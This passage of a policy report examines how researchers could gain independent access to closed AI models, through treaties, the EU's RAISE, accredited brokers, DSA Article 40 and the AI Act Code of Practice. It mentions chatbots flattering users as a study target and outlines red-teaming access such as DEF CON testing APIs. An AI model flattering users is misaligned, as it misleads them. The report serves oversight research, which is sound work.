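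A facility that owned its models could give researchers any access it chose, including to weights and training data, and could keep old versions for as long as anybody needed them. For many questions about how models learn, this would be better than any interface a company is likely to offer. But researchers could not use the facility's models to find out whether products from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic flatter their users, because companies train their systems differently and a public model might not share that fault. To check those products, researchers would still need access from the developers.

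The expense also makes it less suitable as a substitute for a clearinghouse. An institution that had spent €30 billion building a model would have its own reason to dislike bad news about the model, so it would need outside scrutiny as much as a company does.

### What an access treaty would need

If developers were willing to supply models voluntarily, a foundation with good contracts could arrange access without a treaty. A treaty would be worthwhile mainly if states used it to make developers take part. But a treaty binds only states, so each member would have to pass its own law requiring developers to participate.

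The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention prohibits, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. Members must also declare certain private chemical plants and let international inspectors into them. An access treaty could similarly require each member to make its developers offer a list of functions to the access body within, say, 30 days of releasing a model.

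The drafters would have to decide which companies counted as belonging to each member country. If the duty depended only on server location, a developer could avoid it by moving the weights to a country outside the treaty. A duty based only on headquarters would not cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google unless the United States joined. Other countries could reach these companies by making access a condition of selling in their markets, though a developer might leave a small market rather than comply.

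**Rights of access.** The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states agreed in 1956, gives inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people connected with nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. A state comes under these safeguards by receiving the agency's help or by accepting them in an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting one member demand an inspection of another at short notice. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers, but it must try to address the inspectors' concern another way.

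These are rights to check a fact, such as whether a plant has made a banned chemical. Researchers would need broader rights, because they often don't know in advance what they will find. An access treaty might therefore let researchers use functions through an interface, and give the body's inspectors a narrower right to enter a developer's premises and check that researchers had the same model as the public. A developer that refused to provide activations on security grounds could be required to justify the refusal and offer another way to run the experiment.

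Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring is harder for states to agree on. They mention that negotiating verification was difficult for chemical weapons and unsuccessful for biological weapons. An access treaty would require less of states than an arms control treaty in some ways, since no state would have to give up a weapon. But governments increasingly see frontier models as strategic assets and may not welcome foreign researchers examining them.

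The IAEA Statute also provides for something like a clearinghouse. Members may give the agency nuclear material in amounts they choose and on agreed terms. Other members can then request material for a peaceful project, and the agency considers whether the project is useful and safe before approving it. In practice, countries mostly supplied nuclear material to each other directly, and the agency became much better known for its inspections. Suppliers had political reasons to choose their own customers, and AI developers have commercial reasons to do the same, so a treaty that left supply voluntary might have a similar result.

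The IAEA forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. Staff of the chemical weapons agency sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Five years would outlast the commercial value of most models, although some training methods might stay valuable for longer. The rules for an access body would have to protect a model's weights and design, but not information about its faults. Otherwise, a developer could describe an embarrassing result as a trade secret. Someone other than the developer would have to rule on such claims quickly enough that the result still mattered when it came out.

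Immunities would protect the body's reviewers from lawsuits over their official decisions, so a developer that disagreed with a reviewer's choice of researcher could complain to the body but not sue the reviewer. CERN's convention allows for immunities for staff and delegates, but not for visiting scientists, and leaves the details to separate agreements with each member state. An access body that copied it would leave most of its users unprotected unless developers gave them a safe harbour or a national law had the same effect.

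Immunity could also leave a developer unable to recover its losses if a careless employee of the body let a thief copy a model. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the agency is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality, though its director can lift an employee's immunity in a serious case. A company whose model was worth billions of euros would probably find that inadequate. Member states could set up a compensation fund, but they would have to decide in advance how much they were willing to pay.

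An access treaty would be of little use if it entered into force without the countries where the developers are based. CERN's convention needed seven ratifications, including Switzerland's, from countries that together paid at least 75 per cent of contributions. Under the same rule, any country responsible for more than a quarter of an access treaty's budget could block it by staying out. The IAEA's statute needed ratification by 18 countries, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so no single power could block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries.

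The IAEA's formula would not work well for closed frontier models, because too many of the main developers are in the United States, which could veto any treaty that required its ratification. A treaty without that requirement might create a body with rules, staff and a budget but few of the models that researchers wanted. Starting without American ratification would still be reasonable if smaller developers were willing to take part and the members could make access to models a condition of selling in their markets.

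Founding such a facility by treaty would be slow. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* traces the laboratory to a message that the physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a conference in Lausanne in 1949. A UNESCO resolution followed in 1950 and an interim agreement in February 1952. The convention came in July 1953 and took effect in September 1954. The interim agreement created a council to plan the laboratory before the permanent treaty was ready. A few governments could set up a similar council for an access body, and test the body's interface with one willing developer while lawyers negotiated immunities.

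Draft AI treaties have tended to have aims other than access to models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit how much computing power developers could use in training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Such a treaty could also provide a legal basis for access to models if a provision for it were added.

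### RAISE and what exists in 2026

As of December 2026, no international facility appears to exist that brokers researchers' access to closed models. Governments have set up international panels on AI, but these assess evidence and do not run a laboratory. The closest thing to an official "CERN for AI" is the EU's Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE).

In July 2024, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would propose a European AI Research Council to pool resources in a similar way to CERN (The Next Web, 2024). The European Commission's *Researchers and innovators invited to shape Europe's AI Strategy in Science* (2025) announced that the council would take the form of the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The RAISE pilot started in November 2025 with €107 million from the EU's research programme (European Commission, *Commission launches 'Resource for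 AI Science in Europe'*, 2025).

RAISE is a "virtual institute" that coordinates money, computing power, data and people in different places. Its pilot budget is about a third of 1 per cent of what Pataki and Reddel wanted for their CERN for AI. The Commission also planned to spend €600 million to reserve time for researchers at "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that Europe has yet to build. By November 2026 that plan was stalling, according to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (2026).

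Hoos and Irgens object to comparing the Commission's initiatives to CERN, because the initiatives have no founding treaty, central laboratory or independence from the Commission. Their description is accurate, but a central laboratory matters less for an access broker than for particle physics, because researchers can use a model remotely. The lack of a treaty matters more, since RAISE has no power to demand anything from a developer.

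The EU's usual method of funding research may also be too slow. Science|Business quotes Anna Kreshuk of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, who complained that some current projects were planned before ChatGPT launched and had little freedom to change. Under such a system, a researcher who applied for access to a particular model might not get it until several newer generations had been released.

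RAISE began taking contributions from companies and foundations in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Mistral, Nvidia and four others among the first to make pledges. Contributors can pledge access to advanced models, computing power, data, software or training. They must show that their support goes beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the scheme every year.

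Google's pledge comes closest to a clearinghouse. The company offered up to 200 European researchers direct access to its frontier models and $3 million in computing credits, according to Reuters' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* (2026). If 200 researchers shared the credits equally, each would get $15,000. The Commission, not Google, will select the researchers from people whom RAISE already supports, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Google diz que liberará a grupo de pesquisadores o acesso a modelos* (2026).

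So a large developer has let a public body decide who uses some of its closed systems. But the purpose is to help scientists do research with AI, so the tools Reuters names include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. The political scientist could perhaps win a place if RAISE funded her, but these tools would not let her examine a chatbot's activations. Google may also have found it easier to let a public body choose the researchers because work such as storm forecasting is unlikely to embarrass the company.

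RAISE has a group on trustworthy AI. According to RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI*, the group covers topics such as transparency, data protection and whether other scientists can reproduce research done with AI. Its stated questions do not include independent access to closed models.

RAISE is still at an early stage. *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy* (Chiang Jurado, 2026) describes it as strongly focused on finding out what researchers need. In June 2026 the Commission opened applications for an academic advisory board (Digital Watch, *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board*), and it intends to develop RAISE further under the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Researchers who study AI models could ask the board to seek a different kind of pledge, in which a developer opens a research API and the Commission, or reviewers it appoints,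 chooses who uses it. A developer would have to volunteer, but no treaty would be needed, because the existing scheme already accepts access to models as a contribution.

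## One central broker or many accredited bodies, the debate since 2024

If a developer let outsiders choose who could use its research API, one body could make all the decisions, or many institutions could share them. Two publications from 2024 had the most influence on this debate. Harrington and Vermeulen argued for an independent central mechanism, while Longpre and colleagues wanted to spread the decisions among universities and nonprofits. Both were responding to how companies ran their own access programmes.

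### Company programmes in 2024

Longpre and colleagues published first, in March. They drew on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who test AI systems. Those involved had a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's programmes. Researchers without such contacts might never hear back, perhaps because companies had backlogs and few people assigned to clear them.

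This is weak evidence of favouritism, because nobody compared the acceptance rates of applicants with and without contacts, and those with contacts may also have had more experience. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample left out people who had no access or were deterred by fear of a lawsuit, and those people might well have had worse experiences to report.

Harrington and Vermeulen followed in August with a survey based on company documents and interviews, but do not say how many people they interviewed. They found that Anthropic gave researchers $1,000 in credits but neither let them fine-tune models nor exempted them from its usage policy. OpenAI took four to six weeks to process applications and did not reply to people it rejected. It had invited about 50 outsiders to test GPT-4 before release, and acknowledged that its selection favoured English-speaking academics in the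 United States, Canada and Britain. It later recruited more widely.

Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that developers could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. But they took the claims about contacts and backlogs from Longpre and colleagues, so their publication does not independently confirm those claims.

Their survey also describes a much more open arrangement at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, where OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied special APIs through which people could enter forbidden prompts without being banned. The 2,244 participants worked on secure laptops. Companies could evidently tolerate hostile testing by strangers when someone else organised it under controlled conditions.

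Much of this is now out of date. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* offers up to $1,000 in credits for any of its publicly available models and reviews applications four times a year. An applicant who just misses one round could wait three months for the next and up to four more weeks for the credits. In July 2026, OpenAI launched a much larger scheme to give 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT's advanced features, beginning with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

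Researchers can now get free use of models more easily than in 2024, but these programmes do little for people who want to study a model's internals. Even OpenAI's fellowship for outside safety researchers provides credits and mentoring but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Government institutes and two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have had deeper access. But Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside access was often black-box and still depended on the developer's discretion.

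### A single independent body

In 2022, Shevlane had already imagined an expert body deciding on access to many developers' models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues suggested a similar body for researchers. They thought some future models would be too dangerous to publish and wanted other ways for outsiders to study them.

Seger and colleagues expected that a company with too many requests to handle would choose people it already knew, even if it didn't mean to exclude critics. It would probably also prefer collaborators who helped its business. They therefore suggested a "multistakeholder" body, in which several interested groups would have a say, to mediate access. The body could also decide how deep each researcher's access should go. Researchers may not know which functions to request, and a developer has little reason to tell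 them everything it knows or suspects about its model, a problem Wagner had already seen at Meta.

Harrington and Vermeulen developed this idea into their eighth recommendation, an "independently mediated structured researcher access program". It would vet researchers and distribute credits, and would also cover studies of models before release and access to internal documents. It would need staff with expertise in different fields and testing methods, including people who study AI's effects on society. Because there are few such experts, Harrington and Vermeulen would probably put the programme inside an existing specialised body. They do not estimate its staff numbers or cost.

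They considered several hosts. In the United States, they favoured the National Science Foundation, which already allocates computing resources through the NAIRR pilot. A consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute could advise the foundation. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI, would have the expertise but need more resources. The UK's AI Safety Institute had experience of testing models and recruiting outside experts. It had also replaced the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Seger and colleagues had suggested as a host.

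An institute that tests models itself would have a conflict of interest in deciding who else gets access. It needs the developers' cooperation for its own work, so it might hesitate to approve a study likely to embarrass them. It would also compete with applicants for time with the developers' engineers. The National Science Foundation would have less of a conflict, but it would have to rely on others to judge whether a request was dangerous.

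The programme could be voluntary at first, run by one of these bodies or by a new organisation funded by industry. Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that a voluntary programme would be enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released new models without letting the UK institute test them first, despite having agreed to such tests, and a broker acting for academics was unlikely to do better than a government.

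They therefore thought a law might be necessary and pointed to the Digital Services Act as a model. Under that law, a platform can object to a data request only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. For AI models, a regulator would enforce access, and an independent body would advise it on the scientific merits and social benefits of each project.

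Relations between developers and government testers have improved since then. Brundage and colleagues cite the UK institute and its US counterpart as examples of deeper access in practice. But a company that trusts a government's own testers may not trust academics the government selects, so these examples don't settle whether a voluntary programme would work.

### Keys for many organisations

Longpre and colleagues propose letting many organisations decide who gets access. A developer would give each trusted university, government body or nonprofit its own API key. The organisation could then authorise researchers in its network without asking the developer each time, and would be responsible for any misuse under its key. NAIRR would help choose the first partners, which might include foreign universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models.

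Organisations would review applications in return for wider participation in testing AI, sparing the developer most of that work. If a filter flagged a dangerous prompt, the developer could trace it to the organisation's key and ask the organisation to investigate. The developer would not necessarily need to know which researcher had sent the prompt, so its critics could have more privacy than under a company programme.

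The developer would still choose who received a key. Longpre and colleagues recognise that the developer might select only a few partners or leave out critical organisations, which would repeat the favouritism of company programmes at the level of institutions. This would be harder if NAIRR helped select partners, but NAIRR could not force a company to issue a key under a voluntary scheme.

EDMO's plan to accredit universities would also have spread the work, so that "no single institution becomes a barrier". But researchers approved by a university would still have had to get the data from the platform.

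Under Longpre and colleagues' plan, the university would already hold the key, so its approval would give the researcher access at once. This is a considerable advantage, because vetting went fairly well in the European pilot and most of the problems came afterwards. However, a key works only for functions the developer has already built, so a university cannot provide activations if the API does not return them.

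### How many reviewers a clearinghouse would need

Suppose a clearinghouse receives 49 applications and wants three expert reviews of each, or 147 in total. In the European pilot, fewer than half of the 15 invited experts were available, which means at most seven. If experts accept at that rate and write one review each, the number of invitations is at least:

147 ÷ (7/15) = 315

If each expert agreed to write three reviews, 105 invitations would be enough. At half a day per review, 147 reviews would take about 74 working days, or roughly a third of one employee's year. But no single employee could judge studies of political bias, biological weapons and the inner workings of models equally well, so a clearinghouse could have enough staff time and still struggle to find the right reviewers.

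Accrediting universities would change the clearinghouse's workload. Suppose 28 of the 49 applications come from 14 accredited universities, two from each, and the clearinghouse reviews only the other 21. It might also review seven of the 28 again to check that the universities were applying the standard properly. In the first year, it would also have to accredit the universities, which might take three expert assessments for each.

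| Arrangement for 49 applications | Reviews and assessments the clearinghouse must arrange | Invitations needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse reviews everything | 147 | 315 |
| Universities review 28 applications | 63 | 135 |
| Universities review 28; clearinghouse repeats seven | 84 | 180 |
| The same, in the year it accredits 14 universities | 126 | 270 |

In the first year, accreditation would save the clearinghouse only 45 invitations. If the 28 applications came from 28 different universities, the clearinghouse would need at least 360 invitations that year, more than if it had reviewed every application itself. Accreditation is therefore worthwhile if it lasts several years or each university sends many applications. A new clearinghouse with few applicants might do better to review all applications centrally and accredit universities later.

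The universities would still have to arrange 84 reviews, or six each. Many already have ethics committees and data protection staff who could do part of the reviewing. Fewer probably have someone who can tell whether a plan to fine-tune a model is dangerous, so the others might invite the same experts as the clearinghouse would.

### How the designs compare

A central broker with a single queue can delay every researcher, and if it loses its funding, access may stop for everyone. With many accredited bodies, a slow committee delays only its own applicants. But universities can be slow too, as Lavinda's wait for an IT review showed, so researchers should probably be able to apply to the central body if their university misses a deadline.

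A company could try to influence a central body by offering it funding or by placing employees on its committees, as four platforms did in the group that designed EDMO's intermediary. Influencing dozens of universities without anyone noticing would be harder, but some of them may also depend on developers. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI has given a group of universities AI resources worth $50 million, and a university hoping for more might prefer not to approve a study that would embarrass OpenAI.

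Holding universities responsible for misuse could have a similar effect, even without pressure from the company. If a university could lose access because of one careless researcher, it would have good reason to refuse studies of dangerous behaviour, which are often the studies where independent access matters most. A developer could reduce this problem by suspending only the researcher involved while the university investigated.

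Other universities might be too lenient, perhaps because they wanted the grants and publications. Suppose each committee wrongly approves a dangerous plan one time in ten, and the committees make their mistakes independently. Someone with collaborators at five universities could submit the plan to each in turn, and the chance that at least one would approve it is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

With many accredited bodies, a researcher refused by one could apply to another, but a shared register of refusals would let later committees see the earlier decisions. A central body would give applicants only one chance. If it wrongly rejected a good study, the researcher would have nowhere else to go, so the central body would need an independent appeals panel.

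The security risk depends largely on what kind of access the reviewers can grant. A thief who steals a university's ordinary API key gets little that a paying customer could not buy, and the developer can cancel the key. A stolen account that can fine-tune a model or read its activations is more dangerous, and many universities would struggle to protect one. A central body could afford stricter controls, but a breach there might expose every developer's models at once.

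Developers would have to build and run a research interface under either design. Charnock and colleagues warn that wider outside access could strain companies' staff, and researchers will need engineers' help whoever approves their projects. A central body could reduce this work by negotiating one contract and collecting common questions. Under Longpre and colleagues' design, developers would deal with each organisation separately but would no longer have to review most applications.

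A system that relies on universities to authorise studies would most disadvantage researchers without strong institutions. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted work. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. An artist with no university would have nobody to authorise such a study, however useful it was. OpenAI's programme has a similar gap. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active affiliation with a research organisation or a nonprofit that does research.

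Even researchers with an employer may not meet the application requirements. Applicants in the European pilot had to show that a state-approved source had accredited their institution as academic. Tromble and de Vreese note that other kinds of research organisation could not meet this requirement, and that regulators would have to find other evidence for them. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the broader concern that access programmes could entrench inequalities between institutions. If only well-staffed universities qualified for keys, their researchers would publish more and find it easier to win further grants.

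EDMO planned to let researchers from institutions without their own review systems apply directly to the intermediary. It also wanted to help under-resourced groups learn to handle sensitive data. The need to serve these researchers is the best argument for keeping a central reviewer even when most applicants are backed by a university.

### One standard and many reviewers

A design that combines a central broker with accredited bodies could keep many of the advantages of both. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reached a similar conclusion about access to data from online services in *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025). It compared three kinds of intermediary. The first would accredit researchers and give them access to a standard set of data that the companies host. The second would handle requests for specific datasets and work with the company to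 assess each proposal. The third would run its own repository, or an interface to the companies' data.

Ofcom found that intermediaries could build trust and settle disputes, but would be costly and complex and need a lot of expertise. It was unclear whether any existing authority could fill this role. Ofcom thought no single approach would suit every researcher, and suggested that technical bodies and governance bodies could share the work.

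For AI models, a central body could write the standard, accredit universities and keep the register of decisions. Universities would approve studies that needed only ordinary API functions, using keys they already held. The central body would review requests for riskier functions and applications from people without a suitable institution. A technical organisation could run the interface, or each developer could run its own and let the central body inspect it.

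A linguist who wanted to compare a model's refusals in two languages could then get approval from her university and start work the same day. The political scientist who needs activations would have to apply to the central body, which could accept her university's ethics review and assess only the method and security risks. The artist could apply to the central body directly and, if it approved the study, test the image generator using the body's own key.

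Studies would have to be sorted by the functions they use, because a harmless-sounding topic can require risky access. The sorting would also need updating. If a function that developers had considered safe turned out to reveal a model's design, the central body could withdraw the universities' power to approve its use without closing the whole programme.

Longpre and colleagues also sketch a procedure for disputes that would fit this design. Researchers would register their affiliation, topic, timetable and any forbidden subjects they planned to test. If a developer's software flagged an account, staff would compare its activity with the registered plan and check whether the researcher had broken disclosure rules. Suspended researchers could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days. That may be too slow for studying a model that changes every few weeks,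 so a central body might restore access to low-risk functions while it considered the appeal.

The main drawback of a mixed design is complexity. A developer might dispute whether a request belonged with a university or the central body, and a university might blame the standard when something went wrong. The central body would also have a lot of power, since it could withdraw a university's accreditation as well as reject individual researchers. A sensible first step would be to start with a few universities and one developer's ordinary API, and compare the universities' decisions before letting them approve anything more sensitive.

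## Laws that could found or bind a clearinghouse, 2024–2026

A developer could decline to supply its models to a central broker or a network of accredited universities unless a law required it to. No country appears to have passed such a law for research on AI models, but lawmakers in the EU, UK and US have enacted or drafted many of the provisions it would need, mostly for social media. The most complete example is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets a regulator order a company to give internal data to a researcher the company did not choose.

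### Article 40, step by step

The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Article 40 lets researchers study the "systemic risks" of these services, such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. They can also study whether a company's measures against those risks work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure, which researchers have been able to use since October 2025.

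Researchers apply through an online portal. Every member of the team must belong to a research organisation, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The team must also disclose the project's funding, describe the data, and explain why the study needs them, for how long, and how they will be protected. Applicants do not have to work in the EU. According to Bruns, Katrin Weller said in her September 2026 talk that a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. The political scientist would therefore have to write three applications to compare flattery in three chatbots, even if all three belonged to designated services.

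A researcher could start with her home regulator or go straight to the one that makes the final decision, usually Ireland's. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, counted 15 of the 25 designated services as its responsibility in its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). It encourages researchers in the EU to start with their home regulator because it expects many applications.

Within 80 working days, the regulator must either send the company a reasoned request or tell the researcher why it will not. The request sets the start and end dates for access, and the technical and legal conditions. The regulator may have the company send the data to the researcher, or require a secure processing environment. If it requires a secure environment, it must obtain documents showing that the operator keeps logs and provides enough computing power for the study. The regulator also publishes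 a summary of each request, so later applicants can see what others asked for and on what terms.

The company then has 15 days to ask for changes under Article 40(5), either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously weaken security or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. Under the European Commission's rules, commercial considerations may justify a more secure form of access but not an automatic refusal.

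A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation within five working days. The regulator may decline to take part. If it agrees, the parties have up to 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last another 40. Treating the two 15-day periods as about 21 working days, a dispute that used every deadline would take:

80 + 21 + 5 + 20 + 40 = 166 working days

That is about eight months, and the regulator can extend the first 80 days if it gives reasons. A developer could release several models in that time. Researchers cannot start mediation themselves, but the regulator may invite them to join.

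Once access begins, the company must supply codebooks, records of changes and anything else researchers need to understand the data. It may not limit standard analytical tools or impose deletion rules that would hinder the study, unless the regulator's request includes those restrictions. This rule would have helped in the European pilot, where a contract kept researchers from ever reaching TikTok's data. The regulator can end access if a researcher stops meeting the conditions. Lawyers writing on Mondaq call this continuing duty of oversight unusual.

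### How much room there is for an advisory body

Article 40(13) required the Commission to write these rules and allowed it to include "independent advisory mechanisms" where necessary. EDMO hoped to become one. The Commission used the power sparingly. Under Article 14 of its regulation, a regulator may, but need not, consult experts before it formulates a request or rules on a company's objection, and their advice is not binding.

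The regulation does not explicitly rule out a standing organisation as the expert, but most proposed clearinghouses would struggle to meet its conditions. Experts must sign a declaration that they have no financial or personal ties to the company or the applicants. A body that OpenAI helped to fund could not advise on an application for OpenAI's data, and a consortium of universities could hardly advise on its own members' applications.

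Such a body could also run the secure environment, which a third party may do, as CASD did in the pilot. If independent, it could supply mediators too. But the company pays for the mediation, so that income might disqualify the body as an independent expert in that company's cases. Whichever role the body took, the regulator would keep the power to decide.

### Forty-nine applications and no approval

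By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and some concerned AI features. The next day, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). An earlier commentary, *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, had anticipated the first decisions in late February.

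Regulators had still not approved any of the 49 applications when Weller spoke on 16 September. By then, more than 80 working days had passed since 19 May, so the normal deadline had expired for all of them. Unless the applicants withdrew, regulators must have rejected the applications, extended the deadline or missed it. No approval appears to have become public since.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) conflicts with Weller's account. It says the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results. AlgorithmWatch itself says it made a request in the first week of the new rules, to learn how many people still visit websites after a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine probably mistook the request for access, since Weller spoke twelve days after their article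 appeared.

The cause of the delay is not clear from the numbers. Some applicants may have written poor applications. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) drew lessons for other researchers from the rejection of their own request under Article 40. The companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial, and researchers often have to guess what to ask for. Preparing an application also takes money, which grant-makers may not provide until the researcher has the data.

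Requests for public data have gone better. Article 40(12) gives researchers a right to data that anyone can see on a designated service. They apply to the company, which decides first, and don't need a regulator's approval. The DSA 40 Collaboratory, a project at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin that tracks the results, had registered 46 applications by April 2026, of which companies had accepted 20 and rejected 14, according to the Global Disinformation Index's *Very Large Online Platforms decide what counts as systemic risk research* (2026). The figures do not separate public from internal data, but the acceptances must be for public data if no researcher had obtained internal data.

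Companies had therefore accepted 59 per cent of the requests they had decided. Once they decide the 12 still open, the figure could be anywhere from 43 to 70 per cent. The Berlin think tank interface explains that the tracker relies on people who choose to report their experience, so the figure may not represent researchers in general.

The most common reason for rejection was that the research did not address systemic risks. X gave a version of this reason for rejecting AI4TRUST, an EU-funded project to detect manipulated content. Meta rejected it because Meta's product terms prohibited "derivative" works, which Meta took to include a detection tool built on its data. An AI developer could use a similar clause against researchers who train a classifier on a model's activations, so a clearinghouse would need to settle in advance whether such work is allowed.

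The Commission enforces researchers' access, and has fined X and accepted commitments from AliExpress. This enforcement gives researchers a remedy that Social Science One lacked. But no company has yet had to answer a reasoned request, so nobody knows how well enforcement will work for internal data.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so researchers' applications for its data should also go to the Irish regulator.

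The Act has no category for chatbots. ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web, and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web to answer 46 per cent of queries, so more than half of its answers would come from the model alone.

It is not yet clear whether the new duties cover those answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the designation does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. However, OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as one of these. Vermeulen argued in 2023 for designating ChatGPT as a search engine.

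Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that a model answering from memory does the same job as a search engine because it has absorbed much of the internet in training and can respond to questions on almost any subject. This reasonably describes how people use the model, but it fits the Act's definition less well. Under the Act, a search engine must let users search "in principle, all websites", and a model without web access doesn't search any. A court might more readily accept the "related systems" argument because ChatGPT uses the same model to write its search answers.

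### Does Article 40 reach the model?

Even if the whole of ChatGPT is covered, Article 40(4) grants access only to "data", which neither the Act nor the Commission's regulation defines. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that platforms narrow the word to predefined datasets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. The Commission's examples are broader and include what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, results of pre-release feature tests, and records of changes to moderation systems.

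On that reading, the political scientist could ask OpenAI for a sample of conversations about politics with identities removed, the results of the company's own tests for flattery, and a history of changes to ChatGPT's instructions. She would have to connect her study to a systemic risk, such as harm to public debate. The records could show how often ChatGPT panders to real users, which she could not learn from a research API.

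Her main experiment, though, needs activations, which a model produces only while it processes a prompt. OpenAI could object that activations for her prompts do not exist, which the European Commission gives as an example of a valid reason for not having data. A duty to hand over records does not obviously include running new experiments, and the test results in the Commission's examples come from experiments the company has already chosen to do.

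The weights are a harder case because OpenAI does have them, as stored numbers. If a researcher asked for them, the company would presumably object that they are trade secrets. The regulator could then require access through a secure environment inside the company. But it would also have to find the request necessary and proportionate, and a narrower interface would be enough for most studies.

The wording of Article 40 also suggests that it does not give researchers access to models. Under Article 40(3), companies must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithmic systems to the regulator or the Commission. Researchers get no equivalent right, so the legislators evidently considered access to systems and gave it only to officials.

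Article 40 therefore probably covers records about ChatGPT and how people use it, and may cover some internal documents about its model. Researchers would need a broad reading of the article, which no regulator or court appears to have tested, to get live access to the model's activations, fine-tune it or use a version without safety training. The article would not give them access to a model before release, and developers whose chatbots are not part of a designated service have no duty under this law to give researchers access.

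The right to public data is also less useful for studying a chatbot than for studying a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the right extends to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which might help a researcher collect publicly shared chats. The regulator would still have to decide whether it entitles anyone to send ChatGPT thousands of automated questions.

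### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to show that it complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts, including members of the Act's scientific panel, to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a developer that fails to provide access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

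Article 92 provides the power over models that Article 40 lacks, but the Commission decides what to investigate. The political scientist could take part if the Commission appointed her to investigate flattery. She could not apply with her own project, and the Act gives her no right to reuse the access for later research. Article 92 could therefore support a government inspector more easily than a clearinghouse.

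The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and Meta has not. Signatories agree to arrange external evaluations before many releases and to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market. Evaluators must have access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. Developers can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They need not provide it for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

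The Code also contains a safe harbour much like the one Longpre and colleagues drafted. A signatory may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service, misusing confidential user data or endangering public safety. The signatory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, and it may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission.

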